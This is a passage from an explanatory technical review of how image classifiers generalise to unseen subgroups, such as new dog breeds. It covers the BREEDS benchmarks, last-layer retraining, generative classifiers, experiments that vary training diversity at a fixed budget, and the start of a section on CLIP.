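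The training dogs are a large, short-haired hound and a small, long-haired dog with a flat face. The test dogs are the Great Pyrenees, a large breed with a thick white coat, and a small breed with big, fringed ears. The classifier has to distinguish dogs from 16 other classes, including wolves and foxes. Its training data probably contain few white dogs but many white Arctic foxes, so a rule that relied on thick white fur would misclassify a Great Pyrenees as a fox.

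Two breeds is also the smallest number that meets Wiles and colleagues' condition that breed must vary in training. A new subgroup often brings other changes with it, and BREEDS measures the combined effect. For example, polar bears tend to stand on ice and snow and American black bears in woodland, so accuracy on the withheld bears depends partly on how much the network relies on backgrounds.

### The cost of an unseen subgroup

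These are the results for ResNet-50, trained from scratch on the source half of each task:

| Task | Training subgroups per class | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

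Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals on the target figures are at most ±2.4 points. The relative accuracies are 0.68, 0.57, 0.63 and 0.47. All four networks did far better than guessing, which would give about 6% on Living-17. Training on two subgroups per class was enough to teach the network rules that carried over substantially, but not fully, to the rest of the class.

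A shortage of photographs does not explain the errors. In *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) count about 88,000 training images in Living-17 across both halves. That works out at about 1,300 per subgroup, or 2,600 per class in the source half, which was enough for 92% accuracy on familiar subgroups. The withheld subgroups were not especially hard to learn either, since networks trained directly on the target half did better on it than source-trained networks did even after retraining.

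Source accuracy was similar for all superclasses, but the drop on withheld subgroups varied widely, so the average of 58.2% is not an estimate for papillons and Great Pyrenees in particular. Some of the mistakes in the broader tasks are also debatable. In Entity-30, the training examples of "fruit" are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, while the test examples include acorns and ears of corn. The test examples of "footwear" include knee pads, and a network that fails to group these with running shoes has arguably learned the ordinary concept of footwear.

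Among the network designs that Santurkar and colleagues tried, those with higher source accuracy tended to keep a larger fraction of it on the target. But later designs have not removed the drop. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five designs from scratch on Living-17 and Non-living-26. On the withheld subgroups of Living-17, accuracy was 53.8% for AlexNet, a 2012 design, 56.8% for ResNet-50, and 57.3% for ConvNeXt-T, a 2022 design. A vision transformer reached only 42.5%, but it was also the least accurate of the five on familiar subgroups.

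Su and colleagues also recorded confidence, the probability that a network assigns to the label it chooses. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on the seen subgroups to 56.8% on the withheld ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. They also degraded photographs of the seen subgroups with noise and similar corruptions until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. Confidence then fell by 19.0 points on average, about twice as much as for the withheld subgroups. A developer who watches for low confidence would therefore notice degraded images more readily than unfamiliar subgroups. Rescaling the network's probabilities with held-out photographs of the seen subgroups reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy on the withheld subgroups only from 27.6 to 19.6 points.

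### Retraining only the last layer

ResNet-50 turns each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. Its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Santurkar and colleagues took the networks they had trained on the source half and retrained only the last layer on labelled photographs of the target subgroups. This closed 81% of the gap between target and source accuracy on Living-17, and between 58% and 75% on the other three tasks.

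Because the features did not change, they must already have contained most of the information needed to classify the withheld subgroups, but the original last layer used it badly. Suppose one feature measures coat curl and another measures muzzle shape, and a network trained on poodles and cats gives curl a large weight and muzzle shape a small one. Retraining the last layer on Dalmatians and cats would move the weight to muzzle shape without changing how the network measures it.

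This can be consistent with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks ignored every feature except the simplest. Those experiments tested each feature by shuffling it, which shows only whether a network's output depends on it. The earlier layers may still compute a feature that the last layer hardly uses.

The useful features may not have come from the network's training on dogs. A network that has learned to detect thick white fur from Arctic foxes can use the same feature to recognise a Great Pyrenees once the last layer gives it the right weight. So the retraining result does not show that the network had learned the full concept of "dog" and failed to apply it.

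Retraining also does not help a developer who has only photographs of poodles, because it requires labelled photographs of other breeds. And since the retraining used only target subgroups, the 86.0% accuracy on Living-17 does not show that a single last layer could classify both the old and new breeds well. The accuracies after retraining are probably also slightly too high, because Santurkar and colleagues chose among 13 learning rates by comparing accuracy on the test data.

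Bukchin and colleagues argue that training on broad labels tends to suppress differences within a class, because the loss does not reward a network for telling a bloodhound from a Pekinese. Su and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how far each photograph's features lay from the nearest class average in the training data. Photographs of withheld subgroups tended to lie slightly closer than photographs of seen ones. This is compatible with the success of retraining, because the last layer only had to classify papillons as dogs, not identify their breed. But it means the features are little help in detecting new breeds.

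### The human baseline

A drop in accuracy on withheld subgroups would mean little if they did not look like the same kind of thing as the familiar subgroups in their class. Santurkar and colleagues checked this with crowd workers. Each worker saw 20 source photographs from each of two superclasses, without the superclasses' names, then assigned 12 new photographs to one or the other. The new photographs showed either familiar subgroups or withheld ones. Each superclass was paired with three others chosen at random, and three workers did each comparison.

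The workers were only slightly less accurate on withheld subgroups, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the confidence interval. They also did better with the superclasses from the edited hierarchy than with those from automatic clustering of WordNet, which suggests the editing was worthwhile.

The workers' scores can't be compared directly with ResNet-50's 58.2%, because choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 17. For a fairer comparison, Santurkar and colleagues limited their best network, DenseNet-121, to the same two choices by considering only its probabilities for those classes. The network was more accurate than the workers on familiar subgroups and less accurate on withheld ones.

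The workers also had far more than 40 photographs to draw on, because they had seen dogs all their lives and still had that knowledge when the word "dog" was hidden. The baseline is good evidence that the superclasses are visually coherent, but weak evidence about how people generalise from a few examples, which experiments with unfamiliar words test more directly.

### Easier and harder splits

The size of the drop depends on which subgroups the experimenter withholds. Besides the random splits, Santurkar and colleagues made easier ones, in which the training and test subgroups share a parent in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which they are further apart. With dogs, an easier split might train on one breed of hound and test on another, while a harder split might train on hounds and test on toy breeds.

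Source accuracy was about the same for all the splits, but target accuracy varied greatly and was lowest for the harder ones. But when the researchers retrained the last layer on the target subgroups, the networks again performed about equally well. The features therefore seem to have been about equally useful in every case, and the harder splits probably just exposed more of the last layer's mistakes.

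The figures in the table above therefore come from one random split of each task, and a different draw of breeds would give different numbers. A developer whose training dogs all belong to one closely related group can expect results closer to those on the harder splits. The guide to the researchers' software, robustness' *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, lists all three kinds of split as options. Its introductory example is a cat-and-dog task with Labradors and golden retrievers in the training set and mastiffs and poodles in the test set.

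### Training methods that add no new breeds

Several methods make networks less sensitive to distorted images, and Santurkar and colleagues tested whether four of them also help with new subgroups. Adversarial training changes each training photograph slightly, in a way that raises the loss as much as possible, and trains the network on the result. Erasing hides a random block of the photograph. Noise training adds random variation to the pixels. Stylised training replaces the photographs with versions that have the texture of a painting, which makes shape a more reliable cue than texture. The results for Living-17 with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, were:

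| Training method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 58.2% | 83.4% |
| Adversarial (weaker of two settings) | 90.4% | 55.8% | 83.0% |
| Erasing | 93.1% | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 46.2% | 77.3% |
| Stylised images | 79.2% | 44.0% | 72.7% |

Across the four tasks and two network sizes, erasing changed target accuracy by −0.7 to +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. With ResNet-50, adversarial training raised relative accuracy by up to two points on three tasks and lowered it on Living-17.

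Training with noise or on stylised images reduced target accuracy by 7 to 16 points across the tasks. Santurkar and colleagues expect that a better choice of noise level would help. They also suggest that texture may be important for recognising these subgroups, which would explain why stylised training did so badly even after they retrained the last layer. Developers therefore can't assume that a rule based on shape will work better on new breeds than one based on fur.

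The four methods all alter photographs of bloodhounds and Pekinese without adding a third breed. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) instead gave networks more information about the labels, by training them on the class hierarchy as well as the final classes. It reports gains of roughly 1.7 to 3.5% on the withheld subgroups of Living-17, which are small compared with a drop of more than 30 points. The advantage held up on two further sets of test subgroups, although ImageNet had no more kinds of wolf to include.

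### Generative classifiers

All the networks so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given a photograph. Any feature that separates the training classes is enough for that. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of a photograph x given its label y. To classify a photograph, it calculates this probability for every label, multiplies each one by how common that label is, and picks the label with the largest product.

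In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built image classifiers of this kind from diffusion models, which many image generators also use. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to a picture, given the picture's label. To classify a new photograph, the program adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise once for each possible label, such as "dog" or "cat". It repeats this with other random noise and chooses the label with the lowest average error.

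To reconstruct a poodle well, the model has to learn about its muzzle, ears and legs as well as its curly coat. If it then receives a Dalmatian, the label "dog" should help it reconstruct the muzzle more than "cat" would, though neither label will help much with the spots.

Li and colleagues trained generative classifiers on Living-17 and Entity-30 and compared them with the discriminative networks in the original BREEDS results, including those with adversarial training and other interventions. For a given source accuracy, the generative classifiers were more accurate on the withheld subgroups in both tasks, so they had positive effective robustness. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30. The generative classifiers also did better under distribution shift on all five of the study's main benchmarks. On Waterbirds, where all the networks were trained from scratch, their worst-group accuracy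 was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training.

The BREEDS comparison warrants caution. The discriminative results date from 2020, and the diffusion model had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for ResNet-50. The diffusion model also worked on compressed images from an encoder that had learned from additional data. Li and colleagues tested the effects of model size and the encoder's extra data on other benchmarks. Larger discriminative networks were mostly no better than ResNet-50. A simple encoder fitted only to each training set gave better results on two datasets and worse results on a third. These checks make it less likely that size or extra data explains the diffusion model's advantage, but neither used Living-17 or Entity-30.

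Generative classifiers can also do worse. In tests on artificial data, a simple generative classifier relied on whichever feature agreed most consistently with the label. When Li and colleagues made the defining feature noisier, this classifier did worse than a discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data. For dogs, the method should therefore help if muzzles are more uniform across breeds than coats are, but it might not otherwise. It is also slow. With 100 noise samples per label, as Li and colleagues used for their two-class tasks, classifying one Living-17 photograph would take 1,700 passes through the network. They say classification currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

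### Pretrained models and withheld subgroups

Developers now usually start from a network pretrained on a large collection of images. This makes results on BREEDS hard to interpret, because the pretraining may have included the withheld subgroups. Every BREEDS subgroup is an ImageNet class, so a network pretrained on ImageNet in the usual way has already learned from labelled images to tell papillons from Great Pyrenees.

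Pretraining without labels can also expose a network to the withheld subgroups. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) used Living-17 to compare fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a pretrained network's weights, with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. The networks in its main experiments had learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, which would include the withheld subgroups unless the researchers removed them. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on familiar subgroups and worse on withheld ones.

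The drop in performance on withheld subgroups also appeared with versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. So a narrow training set can apparently damage a broader concept that the network had already learned.

It is unclear how many of the subgroups are new to CLIP. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, adapt CLIP with a few labelled images per class and test it on benchmarks that include Living-17 and Entity-30. They state that CLIP's pretraining data do not overlap with the ImageNet-related datasets they use. Even if no photograph occurs in both, the pretraining data could contain thousands of other photographs of papillons with captions that name the breed. Their method also retrieves extra training images from the web for each class, and a search for "dog" would probably return some of the withheld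 breeds.

*CHiLS* (2023) provides indirect evidence that CLIP has learned to recognise many of the subgroups. The method has CLIP choose among the names of subgroups, such as "papillon", and then converts the answer to the wider class. On every dataset that came with its own list of subgroups, including the BREEDS tasks, this was more accurate than having CLIP choose among the class names directly. The name "papillon" would be of little help to a model that had never associated it with pictures of the breed.

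Su and colleagues ran a cleaner test, on a separate dataset with 25 classes, in which the withheld subgroups are missing from the pretraining labels. The seen subgroups belong to the usual thousand ImageNet classes, while the 3,872 withheld subgroups occur only in a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Without pretraining, ResNet-50 was 30 points less accurate on the withheld subgroups than on the seen ones. Pretraining on the thousand classes left this gap almost unchanged, although it made the network less overconfident.

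This is one comparison with a fairly small pretraining set, so it can't establish what much broader pretraining would do. But it suggests that pretrained models that score well on Living-17 may do so partly because their pretraining data included the withheld breeds.

### The number of subgroups in training

BREEDS cannot show how much a third or a tenth breed would have helped, because each task fixes the number of training subgroups per class. Comparing tasks does not isolate the effect of that number either. Entity-13 has ten training subgroups per class and Living-17 has two, but Entity-13 also has broader classes ("mammal" rather than "dog"), fewer of them, and about five times as many training photographs in each. Target accuracy is four points higher on Entity-13, and any of these other differences could have contributed to that gap or hidden a larger benefit from the extra subgroups.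 None of the four tasks trains on a single subgroup per class, such as only poodles for "dog".

Su and colleagues found that networks trained on their 25-class dataset were less overconfident about withheld subgroups when the training data included many other subgroups of the same class, such as the 117 for "dog". Classes with more subgroups probably also had more photographs, which could explain the result. To separate the two effects, one has to vary the number of subgroups while keeping the number of photographs fixed, as Su and colleagues also did on a small scale.

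## Experiments that change variety while keeping the number of images fixed

Researchers can separate the effect of variety from that of quantity by fixing the total number of images and dividing it among more or fewer kinds of example. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) did this with images of vehicles and handwritten digits. Networks trained on more kinds, with fewer images of each, did better on kinds withheld from training. Later experiments show that the benefit depends on which part of the training data becomes more varied, and on whether it varies in the property that changes in the test.

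### What a fixed budget tests

Suppose a developer adds 10,000 photographs of terriers to a training set of 10,000 photographs of poodles, and the classifier becomes more accurate on Dalmatians. The improvement could come from the second breed or from having twice as many photographs. Training another classifier on 5,000 poodles and 5,000 terriers would help to distinguish between these explanations. If it is also more accurate on Dalmatians than the classifier trained on 10,000 poodles, the improvement must come from the second breed, because the total is the same and there are fewer poodles.

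With N images and k equally common kinds, each kind gets N/k images. Experiments that fix N therefore measure the net effect of having more variety but fewer examples of each kind. This is the right comparison for a developer who pays for each labelled photograph, but the result can depend on N. With 100 breeds, 100,000 photographs provide 1,000 of each, which is plenty for many purposes, but 100 photographs provide only one of each.

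### A grid of objects and viewpoints

Madan and colleagues trained networks to name both the object in an image and the viewpoint. They arranged each dataset as a square grid with a row for every category of object and a column for every viewpoint, so that each cell held all the images of one category from one viewpoint. Their four main datasets were:

| Dataset | Images | Grid | Withheld cells | Training images |
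|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M | Photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 × 6 | 6 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | Realistic computer renderings of five car models in city streets | 5 × 5 | 5 | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position | Handwritten digits in one of nine positions | 9 × 9 | 9 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | Handwritten digits in one of nine sizes | 9 × 9 | 9 | 54,000 |

In the two digit datasets, position or size takes the place of viewpoint.

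The researchers first withheld one cell from every row and every column, and used these cells to test all the networks. They then built several training sets from the remaining cells. Each set had more cells than the last but the same total number of images, and within each set, every row and column had the same number of cells. In Biased-Cars, for example, a training set with ten cells shows each car from two directions and has 340 images per cell. One with twenty cells shows each car from four directions and has 170 images per cell. Both sets contain all five cars and all five directions, and differ only in how many of the pairings they include.

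The main test therefore measures how well a network recognises new combinations of familiar factors. If the withheld combination is a Ford Thunderbird from the side, the network has trained on Thunderbirds from other directions and on other cars from the side. A new breed of dog is harder in this respect, because breed belongs to only one class and a network can't learn what a Dalmatian looks like from photographs of cats. Madan and colleagues also ran a test closer to the case of a new breed. They trained networks on cars seen between the front and the side, then tested them on naming the same cars seen between the side and the back. No training image showed any car from those directions, but networks with more varied training data still did better.

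### Accuracy on seen and unseen combinations

In all four datasets, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially as the training set covered more combinations. Accuracy on new images of the seen combinations fell somewhat. Madan and colleagues attribute the fall to the task becoming harder, since each category and each viewpoint then covers more diverse images. The test of seen combinations also grew to include the added combinations, so part of the fall may come from harder test images rather than worse performance on the same ones.

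A developer who measured accuracy only on a held-back sample of each collection would therefore have preferred the least varied training set, even though variety was beneficial here.

The main results use the geometric mean of category accuracy and viewpoint accuracy (the square root of their product). A network that gets 90% of categories and 40% of viewpoints right scores 60%. This combined score rose consistently with variety, but the separate accuracies did not always rise, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of cells. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accuracy generally rises with variety than that every added viewpoint improves category accuracy.

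A larger set of viewpoints is more likely to include one close to the withheld viewpoint, but this can't fully explain why accuracy rises with variety. To test this, the researchers started with the cells whose viewpoints were closest to the withheld ones, then added cells farther and farther away. Because the total number of images was fixed, each addition replaced some of the most similar images with less similar ones, yet accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose.

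How far the result generalises also depends on the sizes of the training sets. For each dataset, Madan and colleagues increased the number of images until performance on the withheld combinations stopped improving, then kept the number fixed. The comparison is clean because more images would have done little, but for the same reason, having fewer images per combination did relatively little harm. With far fewer images in total, spreading them over more combinations could do more harm. On UIUC 3D, a photographic dataset with only 1,700 training images, variety still helped, but accuracy on the withheld combinations was low.

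The trend also appeared with several other convolutional network designs. All of these networks were trained from scratch, so earlier training on photographs of cars could not explain the results.

Part of the benefit probably comes from removing a shortcut. If each of five cars appears from two directions, each direction occurs with only two cars. The network can use the direction as a clue to which car it is, and this clue is always wrong in the main test, which uses only combinations of car and direction that never occurred in training. When each car appears from four directions, a direction rules out only one of the five cars, so the network gains much less from the clue.

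Adding Dalmatians to a set of poodles weakens the coat-curl shortcut in the same way.

### Neurons that respond to a category from every viewpoint

Madan and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the networks' neurons, the internal units that each produce a high number for some images and a low number for others. A neuron that is active for Thunderbirds seen from any viewpoint, and inactive for other cars, would help a network recognise a Thunderbird from a new direction.

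They measured this by averaging each neuron's activity over the images in each cell of the grid and rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1. The neuron's preferred category is the row with the highest total. If â is its average activity for the preferred category and ā is its average for all the others, its selectivity for category is

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

Its invariance to viewpoint depends on how much its activity varies along the preferred row:

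I = 1 − (highest activity in the row − lowest activity in the row)

The specialisation score is the geometric mean of S and I, √(S × I), so a neuron scores highly only if both are high. If a neuron is more selective for viewpoint than for category, its score is calculated with the roles of viewpoint and category reversed.

Here are two hypothetical neurons from a network that names dogs, cats and horses, both of which prefer dogs:

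| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog from the front | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog from the side | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dog from the back | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average for cats and horses | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Selectivity | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Invariance | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Specialisation | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Neuron B responds mainly to dogs seen from the front. If the training photographs showed dogs only from the front, neurons A and B would be equally useful in training, so the labels would not favour A.

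The median specialisation score in the last convolutional layer rose steadily as the training data covered more combinations, and so did accuracy on the withheld combinations. The differences were larger in invariance than in selectivity. Variety therefore seems to change the features themselves, not only the weights that the last layer gives them. This adds to the BREEDS results, where retraining the last layer alone recovered most of the lost accuracy.

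Madan and colleagues found that specialisation also increased when a network had a separate branch for each task instead of using the same internal features for both. The separate networks did much better than the shared ones on withheld combinations, even with only an eighth as many neurons, although the shared networks did as well or slightly better on seen combinations. A shared network has to preserve information about viewpoint to identify it, which may make it harder to form features that don't vary with viewpoint.

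The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Specialisation and accuracy rose together, but the experiment didn't change the neurons directly to test whether accuracy would change too. A network could also generalise by combining many neurons, none of which is invariant on its own. Recognising dogs also requires a network to cope with many more arrangements of parts from each viewpoint than recognising cars does, because a dog can sit, run or curl up while a car keeps its shape.

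### Variety in pretraining

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They varied the pretraining images, then fine-tuned every network on the same task and measured its robustness on that task.

Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on about 130,000 photographs from iWildCam-WILDS, where the task is to identify 182 kinds of animal in photographs from automatic cameras. They tested the networks separately on photographs that the same cameras took on other days and on photographs from different cameras. They scored the networks by macro F1, which combines precision with the share of each species' photographs that the network finds, and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

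The researchers then compared effective robustness, which is how much better a network performs on new cameras than its performance on familiar cameras would predict. At the same level of performance on familiar cameras, networks pretrained on all of ImageNet did better on new ones than networks trained only on wildlife photographs. The researchers changed the pretraining data to see which of its properties preserved this advantage.

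In one experiment, researchers chose 16 broad classes from ImageNet, each with 12 subgroups. They pretrained networks to predict the broad classes, using 4, 8 or 12 subgroups per class. Each training set had about 80,000 images, or about 1,250 per subgroup with four subgroups per class and about 420 with twelve. The trend lines after fine-tuning were nearly the same in all three cases. A similar experiment with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi, gave the same result.

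Effective robustness also stayed the same when 60,000 ImageNet training images were spread over four times as many classes, with a quarter as many images per class. The result was the same with 300,000 images.

Other changes did make a difference:

- **Quantity.** Reducing the number of pretraining images lowered effective robustness. With 25,000 images, networks were still clearly more robust than without pretraining, but with 5,000 the advantage had roughly disappeared.
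- **Label detail.** Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 broader ones reduced robustness slightly. It didn't fall noticeably further until the researchers merged them into 17. Even five labels were better than no pretraining.

Networks pretrained only on inanimate objects were about as robust as those pretrained only on animals, although the animal-trained networks had slightly higher F1 scores. Ramanujan and colleagues checked a sample of ImageNet photographs with several expert-reviewed labels and found that only 1.1% were labelled as containing both an animal and an object, so animals in the object photographs are unlikely to explain the similar robustness.

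The effect of quantity here is compatible with the earlier finding that a larger training set drawn from the same distribution doesn't increase effective robustness, because this comparison starts from almost no pretraining, when a network has few general visual features to transfer. In a separate test with image-text models, increasing the pretraining set from 10 million to 100 million examples made no significant difference to robustness.

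### Why the two results can both hold

Madan and colleagues varied the images from which the network learned the test classes. Ramanujan and colleagues instead varied the pretraining images, and every network then learned the test classes from the same wildlife photographs. For the dog classifier, this would be like pretraining one network on four kinds of mammal and another on twelve, then training both on the same photographs of poodles and cats. If the two networks performed equally well, we would learn little about the effect of adding Dalmatians to the second stage.

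The pretraining comparison also starts at four subgroups, and its classes are broad. The subgroups of "mammal" include Siamese cats, ibexes, hippopotamuses, dugongs, llamas and four breeds of dog. Four subgroups from this list would usually differ much more than four breeds of dog do. The experiment therefore tests whether a fairly varied class benefits from more variety, not whether a network can learn "mammal" from Siamese cats alone.

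The choice of budget partly explains this limit. ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs of each subgroup, so a budget of 80,000 images requires at least about four subgroups in each of 16 classes. With one subgroup per class, the budget would have to be about 20,000 images. Pretraining still gave a clear advantage with only slightly more images (25,000), so such an experiment might be informative.

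The tests also differed. Madan and colleagues' test changed the same property that had been varied in training. In iWildCam, a camera in a new place changes the background, the lighting and the distance to the animal, but the network doesn't have to identify new subgroups of animal, so pretraining on more breeds may not help.

The difference in measures does not explain the disagreement. Madan and colleagues found higher accuracy on unseen combinations and lower accuracy on seen ones, which would also count as a gain in effective robustness against any rising trend line. A null result on effective robustness doesn't mean that variety was useless, though, because an increase in variety could raise performance on both familiar and new cameras and leave effective robustness unchanged.

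Ramanujan and colleagues' ranking of quantity, label detail and variety may also be specific to wildlife cameras. When they fine-tuned on one visual style and tested on another, ImageNet pretraining gave no distinct advantage in effective robustness for most pairs of styles. It did give an advantage when they fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, but merging the pretraining labels into 232 groups removed nearly all of it. The same change had only a slight effect for wildlife. They did not repeat the experiment on subgroups with the visual-style images.

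The two results are therefore compatible, though neither study tested this explanation directly. Doing so would require varying the subgroups in both training stages and then testing on withheld subgroups.

### More subjects from the same image generator

The effect of variety can also depend on how a network trains. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, replicated an experiment by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues on telling real photographs from computer-generated images. The generated images in the training set all came from one type of generator, ProGAN, and showed up to 20 kinds of subject, such as cats and horses, with a separately trained copy of ProGAN for each. The test covered 11 image-producing methods, ten of them new to the classifier.

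The main measure was average precision, which reflects how well the classifier ranks generated images above real ones. Random ranking would give 50%. Frank and Holz trained some classifiers on ordinary images and others with data augmentation, randomly applying blur and JPEG compression to the training images.

With augmentation, mean average precision rose from 84.3% with two subjects to 90.0% with four and 93.8% with twenty. Without augmentation, it was 90.4% with two subjects and 89.7% with twenty. So variety helped only when augmentation was used, and augmentation made the classifier worse with only two subjects.

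Frank and Holz suggest that augmentation keeps the network from fitting the training images too closely. For example, ProGAN may leave similar fine pixel patterns in pictures of cats and of horses, and the network could overfit by relying on them. Adding more subjects would not make these patterns a less reliable sign that an image is generated, because all the generated training images would still contain them. Blur and compression can disrupt the patterns, which would force the network to look for other differences.

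This experiment did not keep the number of images fixed. The full set had 36,000 images for each subject, so the sets with fewer subjects appear to have had fewer images too. The gain with augmentation could therefore come partly from having more images.

It is also unclear where the gain levels off. Wang and colleagues saw no further improvement between 16 and 20 subjects, while Frank and Holz measured a rise of two points. Two of the 11 tests accounted for more than the whole rise, and both gave unstable results when the researchers repeated training. After they corrected a difference between their augmentation and the original, the result for 20 subjects was 91.4%, about the same as their earlier figure for 16.

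### One, two and three driving conditions

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) compare driving programs in a simulator. These programs choose steering and speed rather than a label, but the question about training data is much the same. Each driving condition specifies the type of road, the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether the program encounters cars or animals.

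The first program trained only on country roads on dry summer days with cars. The second also trained on the same roads at night, and the third added city driving by day. All three used frozen features from BLIP-2, a large image-text model, so they started with a broad visual training. These are some of their success rates:

| Test condition | One training condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
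| Country, summer, dry, day, cars | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Same, but in autumn | 96.6% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Same, but in the city | 60.6% | 70.1% | In training |
| City in the rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| City in the rain, with animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Country at night, with animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Country in winter snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

All three programs trained on the first condition. Adding night driving to the training data improved performance in dry city driving by day but slightly worsened it in city driving in the rain. It also worsened performance in night driving with animals, even though the program had now trained at night. Adding city driving had a more consistent effect. The third program did better than the first in all four city conditions that neither had trained on, by 0.8 to 23.9 points.

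Each figure comes from 100 test drives, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Mallak and Maalouf don't say how much data each program in this comparison was trained on. If the second and third had more, some of their gains could come from quantity rather than variety. The losses are easier to attribute to variety, since extra data would not normally be expected to cause them.

Another of their comparisons shows how easily quantity and variety can be confused. They report that training on 14 recorded drives instead of 5 raised average success in unfamiliar conditions by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%. But the 5 drives were recorded in spring and the 14 in summer. Training on 5 summer drives gave 52.4%, so the additional summer drives added only 4.8 points. Training on a single autumn drive gave 51.5%, which was also better than the 5 spring drives. None of these programs had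 pretrained image features.

The choice of season can thus matter as much as the number of recordings, though the averages are not fully comparable. Mallak and Maalouf define unfamiliar conditions by how many factors differ from training, so a program trained on spring recordings and one trained on autumn recordings are tested on partly different conditions.

### Diminishing returns and the choice of what to add

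These experiments use different tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined into a single curve, but they suggest that the first few kinds are often the most valuable. With augmentation, going from two subjects to four in the generated-image study raised average precision by 5.7 points, while going from four to eight made no difference. In the pretraining study, going from four subgroups to twelve had no visible effect. In Madan and colleagues' experiments with vehicles and digits, performance on withheld combinations kept rising as the number of training combinations grew, but each class had at most eight viewpoints, positions or sizes in training.

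Adding more breeds might bring diminishing returns, as a calculation shows. Suppose a share s of all breeds has some property, such as a short coat. If a developer picks k breeds at random, the probability that none has the property is about (1 − s)^k.

| Breeds in training | Chance of missing a property found in 40% of breeds | Chance of missing one found in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 90% |
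| 4 | 13% | 81% |
| 8 | 2% | 66% |
| 16 | Below 0.1% | 44% |

Four breeds will probably include any common property, so adding more breeds mostly repeats properties already covered. But even 16 random breeds would miss a property found in 5% of breeds almost half the time. Average accuracy over many test breeds could therefore level off while accuracy on a few unusual breeds remained poor.

Choosing breeds deliberately is more efficient, especially when the number of images is fixed. In the earlier example, a classifier could use coat curl and muzzle shape, and it began to classify short-haired dogs correctly only when they made up more than a ninth of the training dogs. A training set divided equally between poodles and Dalmatians meets this condition, but in one divided equally among Dalmatians and nine curly-coated breeds, only a tenth of the dogs are short-haired, so the classifier would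 mislabel every short-haired dog.

New images are useful if they vary the property expected to change when the classifier is used. They needn't closely resemble the eventual test cases, since training on viewpoints far from the withheld ones also helped Madan and colleagues' networks with those. A developer with 10,000 images of poodles who expects the classifier to be used on dogs of all kinds would probably do better to replace half of them with images of beagles than with images of bichons frises, another curly-coated breed. If the classifier will instead be used on poodles in unfamiliar places, the replacements should show poodles against different backgrounds.

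## Image-text models trained on very broad data

A developer can start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, instead of choosing which breeds or backgrounds to add. The best-known early example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image than earlier classifiers did, so it seemed possible that broad enough data would eliminate the loss. Later experiments showed that much of CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings came from having many of them in its training data. Broad training also improves accuracy on styles missing from the training data, but by less, and for some styles hardly at all.

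### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images, each paired with text that accompanied it online. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

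Each training step uses 32,768 images and their texts. That makes about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are correct. The loss falls when the correct pairs become more similar and the others less similar. The networks can therefore learn about both the breed and the setting from a photograph captioned "our Dalmatian on the beach", because either could help match the image to its text.

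To classify photographs, the developer writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat". If s_k is the similarity between the photograph and the text for class k, and t is a scaling factor set in training, then

P(class k) = e^(t × s_k) / (sum of e^(t × s_j) over all classes j)

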